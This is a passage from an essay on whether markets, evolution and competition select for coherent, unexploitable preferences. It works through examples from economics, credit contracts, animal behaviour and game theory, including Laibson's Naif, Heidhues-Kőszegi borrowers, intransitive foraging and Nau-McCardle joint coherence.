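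Now suppose that heads means an economic boom that doubles everyone's payout. The cautious trader would be richer after heads, so his worst case is that heads is unlikely. He therefore acts as if the chance of heads were 0.4, and puts 40 per cent of his wealth on it. The logarithm of his wealth relative to the accurate trader's again falls by about 0.0204 per round, so his caution leads to the same loss as the original second trader's foolishness. He is ruined because he pays too much to avoid a risk that someone has to bear.

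Incomplete preferences, by contrast, can leave a trader's choice of bet undetermined. Suppose a trader with logarithmic preferences also thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, but prefers one plan to another only if it looks better at every chance in that range. Traders with logarithmic preferences stake in proportion to their beliefs, so he finds any share from 40 to 60 per cent on heads acceptable.

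If he always splits his money equally, he keeps up with the accurate trader forever. If he always puts 60 per cent on heads, he loses half his relative wealth every 34 rounds. Tossing a coin each time to decide between 40 and 60 per cent would cost him just as much on average. So this market would select against some ways of choosing within a gap in one's preferences, but not against having the gap. Similarly, Thornley's clever trader can take money from an agent that tosses coins but not from one that remembers what it turned down.

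Kogan and colleagues modelled traders whose enjoyment of consumption depends on what they are used to, or on what their neighbours have. They found that these preferences change how traders feel about risk, but that the usual conditions for survival still apply after accounting for this change. These traders still maximise a kind of expected utility, so the result doesn't extend to traders with cyclic preferences.

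### Competition among exploiters

A market might also protect exploitable traders from people who want to exploit them. The economist David Laibson illustrates this with a person who thinks that eating an apple will save her life. She would pay $10,000,000 for one, but a shop with competitors will sell it to her for the same price everyone else pays. But if she believes that only apples from one farm will save her, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge her far more.

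Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, developed this idea into a theorem about preferences that change over time. If many traders compete and a consumer can deal with any of them, she will never make a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with. This holds even if she predicts her own behaviour incorrectly.

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) gives the example of a consumer called Naif, who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Today, she gives each later day half the weight of today, so she wants to eat equal amounts on both. But when tomorrow comes, she will give the last day half the weight of tomorrow, so she will want to eat twice as much tomorrow as on the last day. She doesn't foresee this change.

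| | With a single trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting food | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader can set the terms, so he makes each offer just good enough for Naif to accept. She ends up with less food on every day, and he keeps about a third of a unit. If other traders compete with him, they bid away his profit. Naif swaps half a unit of tomorrow's food for half a unit of the next day's, then changes her mind and swaps it back at the same rate, losing nothing.

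Naif would have been safe even from the single trader if she had foreseen her change of mind. She can therefore be exploited only if she fails to foresee that change and the trader has no rivals.

This protection makes it harder to argue that markets drive out inconsistent preferences. Laibson describes two money-pump arguments that economists have used to dismiss such preferences. One is that the losses would bankrupt people who have them, so those people can't play a large part in the economy. The other is that people rarely make self-impoverishing trades, so they must rarely have preferences that would lead to them. If competition prevents the losses, neither argument works. Naif would keep her inconsistent preferences and her food, and an observer who saw no money pumps would learn little about how many people are like her.

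The theorem assumes that a consumer's preferences are time-separable, meaning that how much she enjoys food on one day doesn't depend on what she ate on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition under which a consumer with changing tastes also can't trade herself into poverty. Neither result covers the coffee drinker, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. Competition might still help her, since a rival could offer the same swaps for half a cent, and another for less.

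But competition can't bring the price below what the swap costs to provide. Hundreds of taxis may compete for the passenger who keeps circling between three cities, but each fare still has to cover fuel and a driver. She avoids monopoly prices but still wastes most of her money. An earlier version of the theorem, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), includes such costs for preferences that change over time. They found that when trading is costly, losing series of trades are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. Naif, who mispredicts hers, would accept both swaps if each cost her a hundredth of a unit, and would end up slightly poorer although no trader had made a profit.

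A consumer can also do badly in a competitive market without losing any food. In another of Laibson's examples, she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. She trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the next day to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units in total, so Laibson doesn't count this as a Dutch book. But by her preferences on any of the three days, she would have been better off keeping what she started with. Foresight doesn't help, because if she knows she will eat too much tomorrow, her best response is to eat more today, and she ends up with the same amounts. To avoid this, she would need a contract that stopped her from trading tomorrow and that no third party was allowed to undo.

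### Naive borrowers

In credit markets, contracts can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models many lenders competing for borrowers who plan to repay quickly but will want to delay when the first payment is due. None of the lenders makes a profit.

A borrower in this model takes out a loan now and repays it over the next two months. Suppose that each dollar borrowed is worth one unit of well-being, and that repaying x dollars in a month costs 0.5x + x²/400 units, so large payments hurt disproportionately. When she signs, she gives both months equal weight. In the first month, she will give the second only 80 per cent of the weight of the first. With an interest rate of zero, the model predicts these contracts:

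| | Loan | Paid in first month | Paid in second month | Well-being, by her preferences when she signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower who foresees her impatience | $200 | $100 | $100 | 50 |
| Naive borrower, as she expects it to go | $250 | $186 | $0 | 70 |
| Naive borrower, as it actually goes | $250 | $100 | $150 | 44 |

The naive borrower thinks a $250 loan is a bargain because she expects to repay only $186. But when repayment is due, she prefers to pay $100 then and $150 later, which gives the lender back exactly what it lent. The lender chose the terms so that she would barely prefer to delay.

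A lender could offer the borrower a contract that would leave her better off than her misleading one, but she would turn it down because it looks worse. Competition therefore doesn't drive out the misleading contract. It only forces lenders to use the money they expect from late payments to offer bigger loans, which tempt her to borrow too much. A monopolist would use the same repayment terms but lend her less.

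She needn't be very naive either. If she expected to give the second month 81 per cent weight instead of 80, she would get the same contract, because even a slight mistake leads her to expect to pay early. If the true weight were 60 per cent, her well-being would fall to about 6 units, compared with 50 for a borrower with foresight.

Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that real contracts look much like this. A typical credit card charges no interest if the customer pays the full balance within a month, but interest on all her purchases if she leaves even one dollar unpaid. In their model, banning large penalties for small delays often makes naive borrowers better off, because a borrower who can delay a little for a small fee misjudges her costs less. American regulations from 2008 and 2009 restricted some such penalties.

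The borrower is harmed because she borrows too much and repays it at bad times. This is not strictly a money pump, since she repays what she borrowed, and the lender is not strictly an exploiter, since it doesn't gain what she loses. The result is consistent with Laibson and Yariv's theorem, which assumes that a consumer can trade with anyone at every date. Borrowers in the credit model sign exclusive contracts, so no rival can offer them a better way to delay when the first payment is due.

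In Heidhues and Kőszegi's three-period model, borrowers who could refinance elsewhere without a fee would never repay more than they expected to. Heidhues and Kőszegi doubt that the option to refinance would help much in practice. Lenders can charge a penalty for leaving, and a borrower who procrastinates may take a long time to look for a better deal. She may also refinance with a loan of the same type.

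Competition may not even eliminate the profits from exploiting customers. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka consider firms that charge hidden fees. Competing firms would normally return the fee revenue to customers by lowering the advertised price, perhaps even paying people to sign up. But people who don't want the product could then take the payment and avoid the fees. To avoid attracting them, firms stop cutting the advertised price and keep some of the money they make from customers who overlook the fees.

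A competitor may not win these customers by explaining the fees to them. Laibson shows why with two imaginary banks. Suppose an account costs US Trust $100 a year to provide. Half its customers unwittingly pay $60 in fees, and the others avoid them by taking $10 worth of trouble. Competition forces the bank to break even, so it charges everyone $70 for the account. Transparency Bank then advertises an account for $100 with no hidden fees, and tells US Trust's customers what they have been paying. Those who were paying $130 now stay with US Trust and avoid the fees, which brings their total to $80, so Transparency Bank has paid to inform them without gaining any customers.

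## Whether competition among agents favours unexploitable rules

A market selects for wealth, but agents can also compete by leaving more copies of themselves, being imitated, or winning fights. Grace suggests that coherent agents may have some competitive advantage over incoherent ones, though she says she hasn't thought this through. A money pump is only one form this advantage could take.

### Replicators with random reflexes

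*Agency and Coherence*, a forum post that its author labels "spitballing", describes a hypothetical population of simple creatures that copy themselves. Each has a random set of reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some creatures' reflexes lead them back to where they began, while others reach a situation by a wasteful route. A few never double back, and if they end up in a situation that helps them reproduce, their reflexes spread.

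Suppose a pond has a cold patch, a mild patch and a warm patch, and its creatures can breed only in the warm one. Each creature has one reflex for each patch, which makes it either stay there or swim to a particular one of the other two. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, possible sets of reflexes.

| What the creature does | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| Settles in the warm patch, wherever it starts | 3 |
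| Settles in the cold patch, or in the mild one, wherever it starts | 6 |
| Settles in a patch that depends on where it starts | 7 |
| Swims in a circle, at least from some starting points | 11 |

The three sets in the top row would soon take over the pond. But the six sets below them are just as coherent, and creatures with those reflexes stop breeding once they settle. A creature that swims endlessly through all three patches spends a third of its time in the warm one, so it would leave more descendants than a creature that always settles in the cold. Selection therefore favours coherence only when it leads to behaviour that helps creatures reproduce. The post includes this condition, but it is easily lost when people summarise the argument as "coherent agents win". If the food in the warm patch needed time to grow back, swimming in a circle might even be the best strategy.

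According to the post, the pressure to be coherent grows once coherent agents are common, because other agents can deliberately create losing situations that lifeless surroundings produce only by chance. This would raise the exposure rate, but only if the coherent agents can also find a flaw, make the right offers and profit from them. A creature that always swims to the warm patch may be coherent, but it can't do any of this. The post adds that developers mostly train AI models without rivals, which puts less pressure on the models to be coherent than scheming opponents would, though enough training might still have a large effect.

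Wentworth has proposed looking for selection theorems that hold across a broad range of environments. The pond example yields a very small selection theorem. To prove it, we had to specify which reflexes were possible, where creatures could breed, and that swimming had no drawbacks. Money-pump arguments include no such assumptions about AI systems. In the comments on Thornley's post, written as EJT, one participant values money pumps as engineering arguments about which preferences can survive among adversaries. Another replies that adversarial environments may explain why humans are partly coherent, but doubts that AI systems face the same pressure.

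### How a maximiser would beat an agent it can't pump

In the same discussion, a commenter asked Yudkowsky to imagine two agents sharing a simulated world. One maximises expected utility (EU), and the other has incomplete preferences but never completes a losing series of trades. If both became more and more intelligent, the commenter asked, "how does the EU agent eat the non-EU agent?" Nobody answered the question.

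The maximiser can't money-pump the other agent, because that agent follows Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than what it has turned down. But Yudkowsky had already said that agents also do badly if they turn down free money. Suppose each agent starts with an apple and $100, and a hundred visitors come by. Each visitor offers each agent $1 to swap its apple for a banana, or its banana for an apple. The maximiser values the two fruits equally, so it accepts every offer and ends up with $200.

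The other agent has a preferential gap between apples and bananas, and an extra $1 isn't enough to make it prefer either one. If it refuses every swap, it still has $100 at the end, but its share of the money has fallen from a half to a third, which could matter if both agents later bid for the same land. If it tosses a coin each time, it ends up with about $150. If it always takes the money when it has no preference between the fruits, it ends up with $200 too. Thornley's policy allows all three, so how much money the agent misses out on depends on how it chooses when it has no preference.

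In a related reply to Yudkowsky, the commenter considered someone who can't rank an apple against a banana but would swap the apple for a banana and $10,000. If she refused a banana and $9,999, she might just have a bid-ask spread, meaning she demands more to give something up than she would pay to get it. Her refusal wouldn't show that she had secretly put an exact value on each fruit. The commenter thinks an expected-utility maximiser who is uncertain what things are worth could behave the same way.

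An agent can also fall behind because it is slow. Another commenter notes that remembering every refused offer takes memory the agent could use for something else. But a coherent agent can be slow too. A reply to *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that takes one unit of time per step and never makes an incoherent step with one that takes 0.99 units per step but goes wrong on 1 per cent of them. The faster agent wins more often than not on any task of up to 68 steps.

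This figure assumes that a single wrong step loses the race. The chance of 68 correct steps in a row is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5 per cent, and it is just under half for 69. If a wrong step only has to be repeated, the sloppy agent needs an average of 1/0.99 attempts per step. Each attempt takes 0.99 units, so its average time is the same as its rival's, however long the task is. Whether competition favours the careful agent therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake and on how many steps must be done in a row.

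Agents can also use force instead of trading. One commenter under EJT's post doubts that proofs about refusing trades apply to a world where other agents don't respect property. A sheep can't refuse to be eaten by a clever wolf. This danger is real, but complete preferences wouldn't make the sheep any faster or stronger. The danger is also no evidence that wolves have to be expected-utility maximisers.

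None of these disadvantages makes an agent exploitable. But an agent that passes up free money, works slowly or won't fight may still lose to its rivals, and a maximiser might win. To predict the winner, we would need to know what the agents can do, what they are competing for, and how many resources their decision rules use, none of which the four axioms specify.

### Animals whose choices go in circles

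Decision rules have been subject to natural selection for much longer than to market competition. Biologists usually measure success by fitness, which is roughly an animal's expected number of descendants. Circular choices can help an animal survive the winter, and *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) gives one reason why they can maximise fitness. An option that an animal passes up today may still be available tomorrow, and it can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

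For example, suppose an animal has to find food at least once in the next two days and can hide safely once it has eaten. It knows two feeding sites, both available each day.

| Site | Chance of finding food in a day | Chance that a predator kills it in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100% | 20% |
| Middling | 30% | 10% |
| Bare | 20% | 0% |

If it hasn't eaten by the second day, it should go to whichever site then gives it the better chance of eating and surviving. That chance is 80 per cent at the rich site, 27 per cent at the middling one and 20 per cent at the bare one. Its best choice on the first day depends on which two sites it knows.

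| Sites it knows | Survival if it starts at the first | Survival if it starts at the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and middling | 80% | 77.4% | Rich |
| Middling and bare | 44.0% | 41.6% | Middling |
| Bare and rich | 84% | 80% | Bare |

The best choices among the three sites form a cycle. The bare site is worth trying on the first day if the rich site will be available on the second, but it is a poor gamble if only the middling site will be. An animal that followed any fixed ranking of the sites would be more likely to die in at least one of these situations.

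A trader couldn't necessarily pump this animal. If he controlled the sites and let it use only one for both days, its chance of survival would be 80 per cent at the rich site, 44 per cent at the middling one and 36 per cent at the bare one. Its preferences among such deals would therefore not form a cycle. The cycle appears only if an observer ignores the site that the animal holds in reserve.

The time an option takes can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes later work on this by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, and compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose two kinds of house are always for sale. House A earns her $20,000 in two months, and house B earns $33,000 in three. If these are the only houses, she should keep buying B, which earns $11,000 a month, while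 A earns $10,000.

Now suppose that half the time when she finishes a job, she can also buy house C, which earns $30,000 in one month. She should buy C whenever it's for sale, and otherwise she should now buy A rather than B. Alternating between C and A earns $50,000 every three months, or about $16,700 a month, while alternating between C and B earns $15,750 a month. Her choice between A and B changes even when C isn't for sale, because a long job now delays her next chance to buy C.

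Other odd choices may have no benefit. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms chose between two odours, labelled IA and DA, and preferred IA by about two to one. When the researchers added a third odour, the worms preferred DA by about two to one, although only about 10 per cent of them went to the new odour. According to the paper, this happens because odours affect how single sensory neurons respond to other odours. Evolution hasn't removed the inconsistency, but that doesn't show that the inconsistency helps the worms. It may be a harmless side effect of a nervous system that uses few resources.

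*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* suggests that choices that look irrational may help animals reproduce, but leaves to future research how far the monkeys' biases affect their fitness. So the models of Houston and his colleagues are better evidence that selection can favour intransitive choices than the fact that many animals make them.

Competition can also be circular, so that a type wins a series of contests and still loses to one that disappeared earlier. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes a laboratory experiment on yeast cells infected with a "killer" virus. Selection acted both on the viruses inside each cell and on the cells themselves, and it eventually produced yeast that was less fit than its own ancestors. Even if a coherent agent beat an incoherent one whenever they met, coherent agents wouldn't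 necessarily be the ones left at the end.

### When the wrong goal wins

An agent's rivals may change what they do once they know what it is trying to achieve. Each player in a game has a real payoff, such as money, but may act on a distorted version of it because of overconfidence, altruism or spite. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that, in almost every game of a broad type, some distortion earns a player more real payoff than none if the other players can see it. If successful types become more common, selection therefore won't produce a population that simply maximises real payoffs.

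The economists use an example of two competing firms. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is $84, minus $1 for each unit it makes, minus 80 cents for each unit its rival makes. If both maximise profit, each makes 30 units and earns $900. Now suppose one firm is 10 per cent too optimistic and believes the $84 is $92.40. Its rival knows this and expects it to make more units, so the rival makes fewer.

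| | Optimist makes | Rival makes | Optimist earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm is optimistic | 30 | 30 | $900 | $900 |
| One is optimistic, and the rival knows | 35 | 28 | $931 | $784 |
| One is optimistic, and the rival doesn't know | 34.2 | 30 | $882 | $799 |
| Both are optimistic, and both know | 33 | 33 | $812 | $812 |

A small distortion costs little. If the optimist overestimated by only 1 per cent, it would lose about 18 cents if its rival didn't respond, but gain about $4.60 if the rival saw the error and cut back. Heifetz and colleagues point out that people can gain in the same way by letting someone with different preferences play on their behalf. For example, an owner might do well to hire a manager who is known to be overconfident.

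Their formula for this example implies that selection would settle on an overestimate of about 13 per cent. Each firm would then earn about $780, less than if neither had been optimistic. A firm that became realistic on its own would earn even less, because its rival would expand.

The result depends on what rivals can see. In the third row of the table, optimism costs the firm $18. Heifetz and his colleagues note that payoff maximisation is stable in other models if preferences are completely hidden, but in their own example some optimism still has an advantage when players see each other's preferences with some error. The general proof also assumes that players can adjust their actions by small amounts, as firms can adjust their output, so it doesn't directly cover a choice between two fixed options.

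The result is strong evidence against assuming that competition produces agents that care only about what they are competing for. It is much weaker evidence against coherence, because the optimistic firm still maximises something, its preferences are complete and transitive, and nobody can money-pump it. Grace mentions that hypocrisy may help social animals, which would bear more directly on coherence because it could even create pressure to appear incoherent.

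### Rules that rivals can see

An act-based constraint can influence other agents in the same way as a visible distortion, and the influence is sometimes harmful. Suppose a delivery company will never damage another party's property, even to prevent greater damage to its own. A rival who knows this parks a lorry across the company's gate and demands $10 to move it. Waiting for the police would cost the company $50 in late deliveries, so it pays. If the company had been willing to push the lorry into a ditch, the rival might never have parked there.

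The company loses $10, but this isn't a money pump, because refusing to deal wouldn't have kept the company in its original position and its preferences don't conflict. A company without scruples would also pay if it had no vehicle strong enough to move the lorry. The constraint still puts the company at a disadvantage if rivals like this are common. It could discourage them by refusing to pay, since a rival who expected a refusal would gain nothing by parking there. But it would sometimes have to take the $50 loss to make the refusal believable.

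Constraints can also attract partners. Suppose a partner can give an agent $10, which the agent's work turns into $30. An agent constrained to keep no more than its share always returns half and keeps $15, while an unconstrained agent keeps all $30. If partners could never tell the two apart, the unconstrained agent would earn twice as much from each deal.

Suppose partners recognise the unconstrained type with probability v and refuse to deal with it. It then earns an average of 30(1 − v) dollars, while the constrained agent still earns $15 and does better if v is greater than one half. If partners also mistake the constrained agent for the other type with probability w, it earns an average of 15(1 − w) dollars and does better only if v is greater than (1 + w)/2. If they make this mistake one time in five, for example, they would have to recognise more than 60 per cent of the unconstrained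 agents.

Partners also have to expect to gain from dealing. They gain $5 from a constrained agent and lose $10 to an unconstrained one. If they never mistake a constrained agent for an unconstrained one, they will hand over money only when constrained agents are common enough.

| Chance of recognising an unconstrained agent | It earns | Constrained agent earns | Share of agents that must be constrained |
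|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 | $15 | more than 62% |
| 50% | $15 | $15 | more than 50% |
| 80% | $6 | $15 | more than 29% |

In the top row, unconstrained agents would spread until partners stopped handing over money, and then neither type would earn anything. In the bottom row, constrained agents would spread only if there were enough of them at the start. A single constrained agent in a population of cheats would get no business unless partners could recognise nearly every cheat.

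Repeated dealings can lead an agent to return the money even without a constraint. If a partner will never return after being cheated, an unconstrained agent can take $30 once or keep earning $15 per deal. If the chance of another deal is always at least one half, returning the money earns at least as much on average. Competition might then favour patient agents that return the money only while it is profitable, and partners would discover this at the last deal, when the agent kept the money. A constraint has an advantage over patience when partners can see that it will hold even in the last deal.

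When others can see an agent's constraint, partners have more reason to trust it, but blackmailers can also exploit it. An AI company that published its system's code might convince customers that the system would never cheat them, but also show a rival how to take advantage of the constraint. Whether the constraint survives competition depends on how many partners and blackmailers the agent meets, and on how much it gains from each partner and loses to each blackmailer.

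### Coherent players who lose as a group

Even if competition left only coherent agents, an outsider might still be able to exploit them as a group. The couple who disagreed about the chance of rain could lose ten cents to anyone who bet with both of them. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extended this idea to players whose choices affect each other. They used this game, in which Ann chooses a row and Ben chooses a column. The first number in each box is Ann's winnings in dollars, and the second is Ben's.

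| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Ann could sensibly choose Top if she expected Ben to choose Right, and Ben could sensibly choose Left if he expected Ann to choose Top. Both choices are coherent, since each is the best reply to something the other player might do. But if Ann chooses Top expecting Right, and Ben correctly guesses this and chooses Left, Ann wins nothing.

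An observer can profit from such guesses without knowing who will guess right. If Ann chooses Top, she must think it at least as good as Middle, so she should accept a side bet that pays her the difference between what Top wins and what Middle would have won. If Ben chooses Left, he should accept a similar bet comparing Left with Centre. When they choose Top and Left, Ann owes the observer $5 and the observer owes Ben $2, so the observer makes $3.

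She makes $3 when both players avoid their middle options and $1 when exactly one of them does. If they choose Middle and Centre, she makes nothing. Any other outcome lets her take money from the pair without risk, because she never loses. Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no observer can profit from it without risk. They proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it can occur in a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted party recommends an action to each player, possibly using a shared random device, and no player expects to gain by ignoring the recommendation.

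The observer profits only if both players accept her side bets, and most games have no such observer. If one did appear, whichever player guessed wrong would lose more than the pair as a whole. With Top and Left, Ben gains $2 from his side bet while Ann loses $5, so competition between the two might ruin Ann and leave Ben better off. A second pair that always played Middle and Centre would lose nothing to the observer, but their advantage would come from coordination rather than coherence, since each member of the first pair was coherent too.

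Nau and McCardle also deliberately leave completeness out of their basic requirements. Players can choose an outcome from which no observer can profit even if they cannot rank some gambles or give an exact probability for what their opponents will do.
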